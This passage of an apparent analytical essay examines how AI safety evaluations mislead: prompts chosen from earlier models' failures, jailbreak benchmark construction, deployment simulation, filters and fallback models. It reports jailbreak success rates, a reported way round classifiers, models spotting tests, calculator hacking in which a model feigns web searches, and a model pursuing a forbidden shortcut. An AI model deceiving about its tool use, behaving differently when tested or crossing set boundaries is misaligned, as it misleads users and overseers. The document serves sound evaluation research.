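An evaluator can avoid the false improvement by rerunning the old version alongside the new one and comparing the two results. This doesn't fix the comparison between A and B, because A's 40% already comes from a rerun. Screening with both systems helps there. If the evaluator keeps every prompt on which either A or B failed, the list grows to 360 prompts, and each system fails on about 29% of them. But a third system with the same true failure rate of 20% and unrelated weaknesses would fail on only 20% of the list, so it would look safer than both.

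Choosing prompts by how earlier models answered them also selects for the judge's mistakes. When harmful answers are rare, more than half of the answers the judge flags can be false alarms, and the prompts that produced them all enter the new test set. If the judge mistakes a particular style of refusal for a harmful answer, many of the same false alarms will recur on every rerun.

### How much the choice of screening model matters

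The two systems in the example have unrelated weaknesses, but real models share training data and methods, so a prompt that defeats one will often defeat others. The question is how much worse the screening model does than the rest.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this on tests of language understanding. They used AFLite, a filtering method that trains many simple classifiers on a screening model's internal representations of the test items and removes the items that most classifiers get right. They repeated the filtering with 18 screening models on four datasets, then tested separately trained versions of the same 18 models on each filtered set.

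Stronger screening models made the sets harder for almost every model. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest screening models. The models' ranking also changed with the screening model. A model that shared its pretrained base with the screening model usually dropped several places and never rose.

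Phang and colleagues point out that some of the reshuffling is probably noise, because filtering squeezed the scores into a narrow range where a few items can change a rank. Noise doesn't explain why the screening model so consistently loses. They also saw signs of this pattern in ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote items until they fooled a particular model. In the rounds aimed at RoBERTa-Large, most models scored at chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. Guessing would have scored at chance, so the lower score reflects how the writers chose the items.

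Stronger screening models also left more items on which the human annotators had disagreed about the right answer. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. The equivalent in a safety test would be a set full of borderline requests and disputed verdicts.

*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammatical errors, shows how strongly a benchmark can favor items that models get wrong. It tested candidate items on a panel of models and included 9% of those that fooled none of them, 33% of those that fooled one, and 95% of those that fooled four or five. Several models score near chance on the benchmark, but the same models scored from 0.68 to 0.94 on a separate set of 541 ordinary items, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low benchmark scores therefore do not mean that the models are bad at grammar in general. However, the gap between the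 two sets exaggerates the effect of choosing hard items. *M-GATE* calls the second set non-selected, but it contains only items that fooled at most one panel model, so it is easier than a random sample would be.

### Jailbreak Distillation

The clearest demonstration of screening in safety testing is *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025). Its method, JBDistill, starts with 200 harmful goals from the HarmBench benchmark. It uses published attack methods and four small open-weight "development models" (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B) to turn each goal into many candidate prompts. The simplest selection rule counts how many of the four models each candidate jailbreaks and keeps the 500 candidates with the highest counts. Zhang and colleagues then run this fixed list on other models that played no part in the selection.

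The list's effectiveness is its average attack success rate over the evaluation models. Its separability is the share of pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, and its coverage is the share of the 200 goals that still have a prompt on the list.

| How the 500 prompts were chosen | Effectiveness | Separability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the candidates | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
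| Most development models defeated | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each goal in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |
| Best prompt per goal, then most models defeated | 80.3% | 75.6% | 100% |

Choosing prompts by outcome raised the average success rate from 53.1% to 81.8%, with the same candidate pool and the same evaluation models. In the formula for system B, the covariance between models is strongly positive, because prompts that succeed against the four small models tend to succeed against other models too.

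The higher success rate made it harder to tell models apart, because when most prompts succeed against most models, their rates differ less. Of the 45 pairs formed by the ten evaluation models, the number with clearly different rates fell from 39 to 32. On the selected list, Gemma 2 27B has a rate of 90.2% and Llama 3.1 70B has a rate of 93.8%. With 500 prompts each, their intervals extend two to three percentage points either way and overlap. This trade-off did not appear for attacks spread over several turns of conversation, where the combined rule in the last row of the table raised effectiveness from 46.0% under random selection to 78.1%, and separability from 68.9% to 80.0%.

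Zhang and colleagues give practical reasons for selecting prompts this way. If evaluators run attack methods separately against each model, the models face different prompts, often produced with different amounts of computation, and small changes in the set-up can shift the results. A fixed list gives all models the same test and needs much less computation to run. Handwritten lists become less useful as models improve. For example, the plain HarmBench goals succeeded only 18.4% of the time. A test that models almost never fail reveals few weaknesses, and JBDistill can produce a new list whenever new models and attacks appear.

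Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the list is unfair to relatives of the development models. They removed the two Llama models from the development set, rebuilt the list, and tested two other Llama models on it. One model's rate fell from 93.8% to 93.6% and the other's from 7.0% to 5.6%. Removing Gemma lowered the rates of two other Gemma models by 1.6 and 0.6 points. All four changes are in the direction family bias would produce, but they are small, and only one model's rank changed, by one place. When they rebuilt the list without any of the original prompts, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the old one, so about four of the 45 pairs of models swapped order.

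This is good evidence that a list screened on several models can be fair to models that were not involved. It doesn't show that the list would be fair to the development models, for which Phang and colleagues found the largest penalty. Ten of the 13 models in a wider test had higher success rates than the development models' average, which suggests any such penalty is modest here. But one of the four development models, Llama 2 7B, is unusually cautious and lowers that average.

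Evaluators can also find hard items without a screening model. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) scored the difficulty of each engineering problem from its mathematical properties, such as whether a standard shortcut fails on it. The team selected the hardest tenth or so of 1,280 problems before running any model on them. But they had chosen the five families of problems with some knowledge of how models behaved, and they limit their conclusions to those families. Harmful requests have no equally objective measure of difficulty, though an evaluator could rank them by severity or by how openly they state their purpose.

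### New models tested on their predecessors' failures

AI companies face the comparison between A and B whenever they release a model, because their test sets often come from earlier models' failures. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card (2025) that it had moved to harder prompts because recent models were close to perfect on its standard set, which no longer gave a useful signal of progress. The new set uses difficult examples from real conversations, built around cases that existing models did not yet answer well.

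OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) shows how much failure rates on such prompts can differ from those in ordinary use. From a broadly representative sample of conversations, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's answers would comply with its harassment policy, a failure rate of about 0.047%. On the challenging prompts, the same model scored 0.790 for harassment, a failure rate of 21%, which is about 450 times as high. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

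In the same system card, OpenAI tests for gender stereotypes with more than 600 prompts on which an earlier model, GPT-4o-mini, had shown high rates of bias. OpenAI describes these prompts as ten times harder than normal traffic, and it divides each model's score by ten to estimate the rate in normal traffic. A single divisor is right for all models only if selection inflated all their scores by the same factor. In the example with A and B, selection doubled A's rate and left B's unchanged, so no single divisor would be right for both.

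OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse less often than Astra does, which OpenAI calls "expected" because attacker models wrote the prompts with instructions to defeat past GPT models. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data. This guards against the possibility that Astra had merely learned one attacker's patterns, but it doesn't make the prompts equally difficult for old and new models.

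The same system card has better evidence that Astra is more robust, from a test in which attackers adapt to each model's answers. The old models therefore don't face a list tailored to them, and Astra still did better. The improvement is probably real, but the fixed set can't show how large it is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement published two days before the system card, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't explain how OpenAI chose those requests, so readers can't judge how much of the gap comes from the selection.

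Users can also do the screening. OpenAI tests factual accuracy by reusing conversations in which users of earlier models flagged an error and counting how often a new model repeats that error. Regression to the mean affects this count, because even the model that made the mistake would not make it every time. A fair comparison therefore needs fresh answers from the old model too.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

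*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares prompts chosen for how earlier models answered them with a random sample of traffic. To forecast how a new model will behave, OpenAI's researchers draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the previous model. They keep each conversation up to that message, let the new model write the next answer, and have an AI grader check it. After the release, they apply the same graders to real traffic to see how close the forecast was.

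The study covers four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern unsafe content or sensitive conversations, such as hate, harassment and emotional reliance. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as claiming to have finished work the model has not done. Nearly all 20 are rare. GPT-5.4, for example, produced hateful content in 39 of every 100,000 answers.

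The main alternative forecast uses OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are real prompts that had earlier induced misbehaviour. They exist for nine of the categories, so the three transitions between releases give 27 changes for both methods to predict. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times.

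Three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions are ties. In the extremism category, no model failed on any of the prompts, so the set predicted no change, which the study counts as wrong. The second and fourth rows below leave out that category.

| Changes counted | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| At least 1.5-fold, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
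| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| All, without extremism | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

It is reasonable to count the ties against the challenging prompts, because a set that can't detect any change in extremism has failed as a forecast. But when the challenging prompts did predict a direction, they were right nearly as often as the simulation over all changes, and the simulation's advantage was limited to the larger changes. The 13 cases are also not independent, since they involve the same categories, graders and company over three transitions. Only four come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers made their forecasts before seeing the outcomes.

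Testing a new model on prompts that earlier models failed can make it look safer than it is. For non-violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on the challenging prompts fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 had stopped failing on the known cases but still failed on others. Based on the past relationship between challenging-prompt scores and real failure rates, the researchers predicted that it would fail 0.7 times per 100,000 answers. The real rate was 11.4, close to the simulation's forecast of 12.0 and only slightly below GPT-5.2's rate of 13.2.

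The researchers registered their hypotheses publicly before they looked at GPT-5.4's real rates. Their first hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The results do not support it. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was slightly larger (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. The 8 of 11 result overstates the simulation's advantage, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where the change was large, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

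The second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the estimates from challenging prompts. In the analysis registered before anyone had seen the outcomes, it did so in 8 of 9 categories (p = 0.006). The researchers later found a mistake in how they had calculated the estimates from challenging prompts. Correcting it improved those estimates, and the simulation then beat them in only 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Because the researchers made this correction after seeing the outcomes, they say the result should not count as confirmation.

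Most of the simulation's forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from the previous model's 11.0 cases per 100,000 answers to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behave. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For coding agents, which depend much more on tools, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation and a copy of the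 code. A model that tried to tell these simulated runs from real ones picked the wrong one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

The results apply only to the population the researchers sampled, which was conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, the API, the coding product Codex and any conversation with a file attached, and they considered only the Thinking versions of the models. Someone with harmful plans might well prefer a temporary chat or opt out of data use, in which case the sample would miss a larger share of harmful requests than of harmless ones. The study has no data on how much the excluded traffic differs.

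Outside researchers have no access to such logs, so the team also tried the method on 100,000 random conversations from WildChat. They wanted a representative sample, whereas other benchmarks, as OpenAI notes, pick small sets of difficult prompts from this collection. With the WildChat sample, the method correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases. Its predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, so even a random sample represents an older population of users.

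Another advantage of ordinary conversations is that models rarely take them for tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from an evaluation, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations. For a group of conventional evaluations, which did not include the challenging prompts, the rate was at least 98.9%. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would look safer in those evaluations than it is in use.

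### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medicine has long had a version of this problem. A diagnostic test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it correctly identifies, depends on which sick people are in the study as well as on the test itself. The physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein drew attention to this in 1978. Doctors now call it spectrum bias, because a study may include only part of the spectrum from mild to severe disease.

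Suppose a blood test detects 95% of advanced tumours and 50% of early ones. Its measured sensitivity would be about 91% in a hospital study with 90 advanced and 10 early cases, but 59% in a screening programme where 20% of tumours are advanced and the rest are early. The false alarm rate also depends on which people without cancer are tested. It may be low for young volunteers but high for patients with other illnesses, who are the people doctors actually need to distinguish from those with cancer.

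A model's failure rate depends on the mix of prompts, just as a medical test's measured accuracy depends on the mix of patients, an effect called spectrum bias. Early medical studies tend to include obvious cases, which make the test look better, while safety evaluations tend to include hard prompts, so the bias usually makes the model look worse. Spectrum bias can also arise when evaluators choose prompts by topic, without looking at any model's answers.

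Testing a new model only on prompts that its predecessor failed is like comparing an old and a new blood test only on patients whose cancer the old test missed. The old test's recorded sensitivity would be zero, so any new test that found a single tumour would look better, even if it missed most of the cancers that the old one catches. The evaluator likewise can't see where the new model is worse, because the set excludes prompts that the old model handled safely and the new one does not.

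### Stress tests and rare harms

Developers use hard prompts to estimate rates in everyday use, but also to learn how a model behaves under pressure and whether it can ever produce something catastrophic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes conventional evaluations as crucial for stress-testing and for rare, severe risks.

Testing only the kind of request that causes failures can greatly reduce the number of conversations an evaluator needs. Suppose that a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations. A random sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing such a failure, and an evaluator would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance. But suppose that all of the failures come from one kind of request, which makes up one conversation in 10,000, and that the model fails on one in 1,000 of these requests. About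 3,000 such requests would give the same 95% chance. If the evaluator knows how common these requests are, they can reweight the result to estimate the failure rate across all conversations.

Choosing prompts this way works only if the evaluator has identified the right kind of request. Random sampling doesn't require that guess, so it can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's researchers found that an automated check of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release. But calculator hacking is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, so the finding gives little evidence of how well the check would find rarer ones.

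| How the prompts were chosen | Claims the results can support | Claims they can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from a stated population | How often a known failure occurs in that population | That failures too rare for the sample do not happen |
| By topic | How systems compare on the listed requests | How often users meet the failure |
| By outcome | That a weakness exists, or that a known one no longer appears | How often users meet the failure, or how a screening model compares with others |

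In an outcome-selected set, one confirmed failure is enough to show that a weakness exists, however the evaluator found the prompt. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that the weakness is absent. In a test described in the Astra system card, OpenAI took the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI notes that the test had only two planted targets and that a rate of zero there does not establish that Astra would respect every such boundary elsewhere.

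## Answers that safeguards block or replace

Even when the prompts are fixed, a deployed system's safeguards determine which answers reach anyone, and so which answers an evaluator can count. For example, an evaluator might have a set of harmful requests and a filter that either blocks each request or passes it to the model unchanged. Y is 1 if the model without the filter answers a request harmfully and 0 if it doesn't, usually because it refuses. The evaluator can calculate three rates from this set.

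| Rate | In symbols | Harmful answers counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare-model rate | P(Y = 1) | All that the model gives without the filter | All requests |
| System rate | P(Y = 1 and passed) | Those that reach the user | All requests |
| Answered-only rate | P(Y = 1 given passed) | Those that reach the user | Requests that passed |

A script that discards blocked calls as errors produces the answered-only rate, even if nobody chose it.

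### How the rates are related

Let a be the bare-model rate, h the share of harmful outcomes that the filter blocks, and g the share of harmless outcomes that it blocks. An outcome here is what the bare model would have written, so a harmful request that the model would have refused anyway has a harmless outcome. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the filter lets the request through:

system rate = a × (1 − h)

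Because 1 − h is at most 1, the system rate can't be higher than a. Blocking only keeps answers from the user, so it can't add a harmful one.

The answered-only rate has the same numerator but a smaller denominator:

answered-only rate = a × (1 − h) ÷ [a × (1 − h) + (1 − a) × (1 − g)]

The expression in square brackets is the share of all requests that pass, a weighted average of the pass rates for harmful outcomes (1 − h) and harmless ones (1 − g). If g is larger than h, harmful outcomes pass more often than harmless ones, so they make up a larger share of what passes than of the whole set, and the answered-only rate is higher than a. If h is larger, the answered-only rate is lower than a, and if the two are equal, it equals a.

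The relation is simpler in odds, meaning the number of harmful outcomes for each harmless one:

odds among passed requests = odds among all requests × (1 − h) ÷ (1 − g)

The same algebra applies to a filter that checks the answer instead of the request. Because this filter checks the harmful text itself, h is usually larger than g. With a filter that checks only the request, h is more likely to be smaller than g.

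The proof assumes one fixed set of requests and answers. If an evaluator runs the bare model and the system separately, the system rate can be slightly higher than the bare-model rate by chance. The proof also doesn't cover users who rephrase a blocked request, because the new version isn't in the set.

### A filter that mostly stops failed attacks

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, provide data for all three rates. They took 100 harmful goals from a public benchmark, wrapped each in text meant to weaken the model's refusals, and collected answers from the bare model, Llama 3.1 8B. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged 27 of the answers harmful. They then worked out which of the same requests an experimental filter would have blocked. The filter scores each prompt before the model answers and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. They set the threshold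 using harmless prompts, aiming to block 5% of them in one version and 10% in a stricter one. The counts for the stricter version are calculated from their percentages.

| Filter | Successful attacks blocked | Failed attacks blocked | System rate | Answered-only rate | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 27 | 0 of 73 | 27% | 27% | 0% |
| Looser | 4 of 27 | 31 of 73 | 23% | 23 ÷ 65 = 35.4% | 5.7% |
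| Stricter | 8 of 27 | 59 of 73 | 19% | 19 ÷ 33 = 57.6% | 11.1% |

In the looser version, h is 14.8% and g is 42.5%. Users receive fewer harmful answers in each successive row of the table, but the answered-only rate more than doubles. Anyone who saw only that rate would conclude that the filter makes the product more dangerous.

The answered-only rate is so misleading here because it depends heavily on how many failed attacks the filter blocks, and those would have caused no harm anyway. A filter that blocked the same 4 successful attacks and no failed ones would have an answered-only rate of 24% (23 out of 96). If it also blocked all 73 failed attacks, the rate would rise to 100%, even though users would receive the same 23 harmful answers.

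Luo and colleagues warn that the filter shrinks the denominator of the rising rate. Blocking requests at random, with the same 5.7% of harmless prompts lost, would stop only about 1.5 of the 27 successful attacks, so the filter does about 2.6 times as well as chance. They object that most of the requests it blocks are attacks that would have failed anyway. The size of the problem also depends on the test set. When they added 100 harmless requests in the same wrapping text, the excess over the unfiltered rate shrank from 8.4 percentage points to 0.7, because most of the harmless requests pass the filter and enlarge the denominator.

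With only 27 successes, the estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between g and h runs from about 9 to 45 points.

### Why the score ranks successful attacks below failed ones

While the model reads a prompt, the filter measures how much attention the model pays to a short marker in its system instructions, and a classifier turns these measurements into a score. Luo and colleagues trained the classifier to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Given one of each without the wrapping text, it scores the harmful one higher 94% of the time. This proportion is the score's AUROC, and guessing would give 0.5. But among the 100 wrapped requests, a successful attack scored higher than a failed one only 22% of the time.

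Harmful intent is a property of the prompt, but success also depends on how the model reacts to it. One plausible explanation is that the filter and the model respond to similar cues. The model has learned to refuse requests that look harmful, so the attacks that succeed tend to look less harmful, and the filter misses them for the same reason. Luo and colleagues offer the related hypothesis that the wrapping text weakens the features the score relies on and separately changes whether the model complies. Wrapping did raise the share of harmful answers from 5% to 27% and lower the AUROC for harmful intent from 0.936 to 0.803. The reversal also appears without wrapping, though only five unwrapped requests succeeded. The experiment doesn't identify the cause.

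It does exclude some simpler explanations. Prompt length explains only about 4% of the variation in the score, and the reversal remains after correcting for how longer prompts spread the model's attention. Some kinds of wrapping text succeed more often and also score lower, which accounts for part of the effect. Among attacks with the same kind of wrapping, the AUROC rises to 0.333, still clearly below 0.5.

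Luo and colleagues repeated the analysis with other scores, models, attacks and judges:

| What they changed | AUROC for success |
|---|---|
| Four other scores based on the model's internals | 0.145 to 0.248 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with a score from its own internals | 0.078 |
| Mistral 7B, with a score from its own internals | 0.470 |
| Qwen3-14B as the judge | 0.220 |
| All model and attack combinations, pooled | 0.313 |

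The Mistral result is weak evidence either way, because that model complied with 68 of the 100 harmful requests even without wrapping. The second judge counted only 14 successes, all among the original 27, which would roughly halve the bare-model rate but leave the ranking the same. The pooled figure covers 23 results, including seven stronger attack methods. None was significantly above 0.5, and 12 were significantly below it. However, all 23 draw on the same 200 goals, and Luo and colleagues estimate that together they are about as informative as 2.5 independent results. No human checked the judges' labels.

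Not every filter produces this reversal. When Llama Guard screened the wrapped prompts, its AUROC for attack success was 0.507 and the harmful share of what passed stayed between 26% and 27%, as the algebra implies when g and h are nearly equal. On 350 adversarial prompts from another collection, Llama Guard ranked successful attacks above failed ones (AUROC 0.625), while the experimental score still ranked them below (0.359).

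Training the score on outcomes instead of intent, with the same internal measurements and the same share of harmful requests blocked, lowered the answered-only rate to 6.2%, or 4 harmful answers among 65. The system rate was 4% instead of 23%. The information needed to stop most of the successful attacks was therefore available before the model began answering.

The outcome-trained score's AUROC fell from 0.930 on familiar kinds of wrapping text to 0.875 on a kind missing from its training data and 0.725 on the other collection. The score also predicts the failures of one particular model, so a developer would have to check it again after every change of model. Luo and colleagues matched the two filters on how many harmful requests they blocked, but not on how many harmless ones, so the comparison does not show how the improvement would affect ordinary users.

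### When another model answers instead

Some safeguards replace an answer instead of withholding it. Anthropic's launch announcement of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes a system in which Claude Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable when classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic told the user when this happened. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted, and only selected partners could use it.

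Let d be the share of requests that the safeguards divert to the fallback model. Then

system rate = (1 − d) × main model's rate on the requests it keeps + d × fallback model's rate on the diverted requests

Subtracting the main model's own rate over all requests gives

system rate − bare-model rate = d × (fallback model's rate − main model's rate, both on the diverted requests)

Blocking a request is equivalent to sending it to a fallback model that never gives unsafe answers, so blocking can't raise the system's rate of unsafe answers above the bare model's. With a real fallback model, the system's rate will be higher than the bare model's if the fallback model handles the diverted requests less safely than the bare model does.

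These rates refer to the diverted requests, which are not a random sample, so an evaluator can't substitute each model's overall average for them. The formula works for any score, so a capability test can illustrate the problem. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Mythos 5 scored 88% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. The safeguards diverted requests from Fable 5 to Opus in 20.9% of trials. Weighting the two averages accordingly gives a prediction of 86.9%, but Fable scored 84.3%. The diverted tasks may have been unusually hard for Opus, or Opus may have struggled to finish work another model had begun. With 445 trials, the 2.6-point gap could also be chance.

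The value of d depends strongly on who is asking and for what:

| Kind of use | How often the safeguards stepped in |
|---|---|
| Early customer sessions | Fewer than 5% of sessions |
| Terminal-Bench | 20.9% of trials |
| Automated attempts to elicit misuse | More than half of conversation transcripts |
| ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software | 407 of 410 episodes |

Most customers were therefore using the Mythos-class model, while someone testing its cyber safety was largely testing Opus 4.8. In the misuse attempts, Anthropic found Fable less susceptible than Opus 4.8, but that result comes from a mixture of two models and doesn't show how each contributed. In ExploitBench, the classifiers acted only after an average of 27 turns, so a single episode can contain work by both models.

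Readers also need to know whether a cited result includes the fallback model. The launch announcement says that the classifiers prevent Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. The system card says that Fable's performance on such tasks is nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, which makes progress on them. Both statements can be true if the first excludes the fallback model's work and the second includes it. Fallback was automatic in Anthropic's apps but optional on its API, so Fable could be used with or without it.

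Outside testers also had to choose between counting refusals as failures and letting Opus 4.8 answer instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable's GPQA Diamond score is 37.6 points lower when refusals count as failures. This difference is the share of questions that Fable's safeguards diverted and Opus then got right.

For another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the article gives a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable completed alone, 17.6% on diverted tasks and 22.0% overall. It also reports that the safeguards affected about 35% of tasks, but the formula would then give an overall rate of 21.0%. An overall rate of 22.0% would require the safeguards to affect about 15% of tasks, so the four figures can't all be based on the same count of tasks.

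The mixture can also change without the main model being retrained. By August, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback model. It had also narrowed the biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

### Which rate answers which question

The system rate, including any fallback answers, measures users' exposure, while the bare-model rate measures how safe the weights would be if released or stolen. Anthropic therefore ran its cyber capability tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. In one test, Mythos 5 produced a working Firefox exploit in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of accessing the unprotected model's biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights.

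The answered-only rate is the probability that an answer is harmful given that it passed the safeguards. Its use is narrower, but it could help a company decide how many unblocked answers its reviewers should read.

None of these rates alone measures the quality of the filter. That requires both h, the share of would-be harmful answers that the filter stops, and the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Block counts are a poor substitute. For example, Luo and colleagues' looser filter blocked 35 harmful requests but prevented only 4 harmful answers. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) makes the same point about stacked safeguards.

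Counting all of a system's refusals is worse still, because the model refuses many requests by itself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two sources. Their filter replaces a blocked answer with a fixed sentence, so they could count its refusals exactly and leave the rest to the model. With the same filter, models and harmful requests, they got very different results depending on what the filter could read:

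| What the filter reads | Filter's share of all refusals |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the request arrives in a form it can't process | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 99% |

The last case can't occur in a real deployment, since only the evaluator knows the plain request. An evaluation that gives the filter that request credits it with an ability it wouldn't have in deployment. Zhang, Guan and colleagues say that their percentages divide up refusals and don't measure harm prevented. A filter that blocks a request first gets the credit even if the model would have refused it too.

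### False refusals

A system that blocks every request has a system rate of zero and an undefined answered-only rate (0 ÷ 0). A low system rate is therefore desirable only if the rate of false refusals, the share of harmless requests that the system declines, is also low. This is a different quantity from g. In Luo and colleagues' test, all 73 harmless outcomes came from harmful requests that the model failed to fulfil, and blocking those requests does not harm legitimate users. To measure false refusals, an evaluator needs a separate set of harmless requests, preferably including some on sensitive subjects.

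Because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones, a filter that blocks even a small percentage of harmless requests can block many of them. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that a product uses Luo and colleagues' looser filter. Among a million requests, the filter would reduce the number of harmful answers from 270 to 230. If it blocks 5.7% of harmless requests, it would also block about 57,000 of them, or some 1,400 for each harmful answer it prevents. A company might accept that ratio to prevent help with a biological weapon, but probably not to prevent a rude joke.

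Anthropic's system card gives both rates for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, covering 16 policy areas and seven languages. The harmful-answer rates below are 100% minus the card's harmless-response rates.

| System | Harmful answers | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, API | 2.91% | 0.03% |
| Fable 5, API | 3.06% | 0.01% |
| Opus 4.8, API | 2.54% | 0.35% |
| Fable 5, Anthropic's website | 1.49% | 0.49% |

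On the API, Fable gives harmful answers slightly more often than Mythos 5 despite having more safeguards, but the difference is within the margins of error of about 0.2 points. The safeguards may have had little effect because the prompts cover many subjects, such as election integrity and surveillance, that Fable's new classifiers don't target. The standing instructions on the website had a larger effect, halving the rate of harmful answers but raising false refusals from almost none to about one in 200. Reporting only one of these rates would hide either the reduction in harmful answers or the increase in false refusals.

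Fable's false-refusal rate of 0.01% is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later statement that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The test probably had few biology prompts, and answers from Opus 4.8 probably didn't count as refusals. An evaluator of a system that replaces answers should therefore also report how many harmless requests the safeguards divert. Users who send those requests get answers from a less capable model than the one they chose.

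Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the cyber classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. After outside researchers reported a way round the safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The announcement acknowledges that this classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, but gives no figure. For the August biology update, Anthropic gave a figure for the drop in fallbacks, but said only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful requests. Neither announcement gives figures for both harmful and harmless requests, so readers can't tell whether the new setting is better at separating them or only stricter or looser.

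## Why separate tests of model and filter do not give the system's rate

A model and its filter may come from different companies, and each may have its own published test. Suppose the model alone gives harmful answers to 30% of harmful requests, and the filter misses 10% of harmful requests. If the two failures are independent, multiplying these figures correctly predicts that 3% of harmful requests will bring the user a harmful answer, but separate tests don't show whether the failures are independent.

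That would be right if the filter missed 10% of the requests that the model answers harmfully. But a published miss rate usually covers all harmful requests, so multiplying the rates assumes that the filter is equally likely to miss a request whether or not the model would answer it harmfully. In the experiment by Luo, Deng and colleagues, the looser filter passed 65 of 100 harmful requests, and the model without a filter answered 27 harmfully. Multiplying these rates gives 17.6%, but the system's rate was 23%.

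### The joint failure rate

Let M be 1 if the bare model would answer a request harmfully, and let F be 1 if the filter lets the request through. Both are 0 otherwise, and their averages are p1 and p2. The system fails when M × F is 1. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so the joint failure rate is p1 × p2 + Cov(M, F). A variable that is always 0 or 1 has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), and the correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Therefore

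joint failure rate = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

With p1 = 0.3 and p2 = 0.1, the product is 0.03 and the square root is about 0.137.

| Correlation ρ | Joint failure rate | Filter's miss rate on attacks that beat the model |
|---|---|---|
| −0.22 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 3% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 4.4% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% | 33% |

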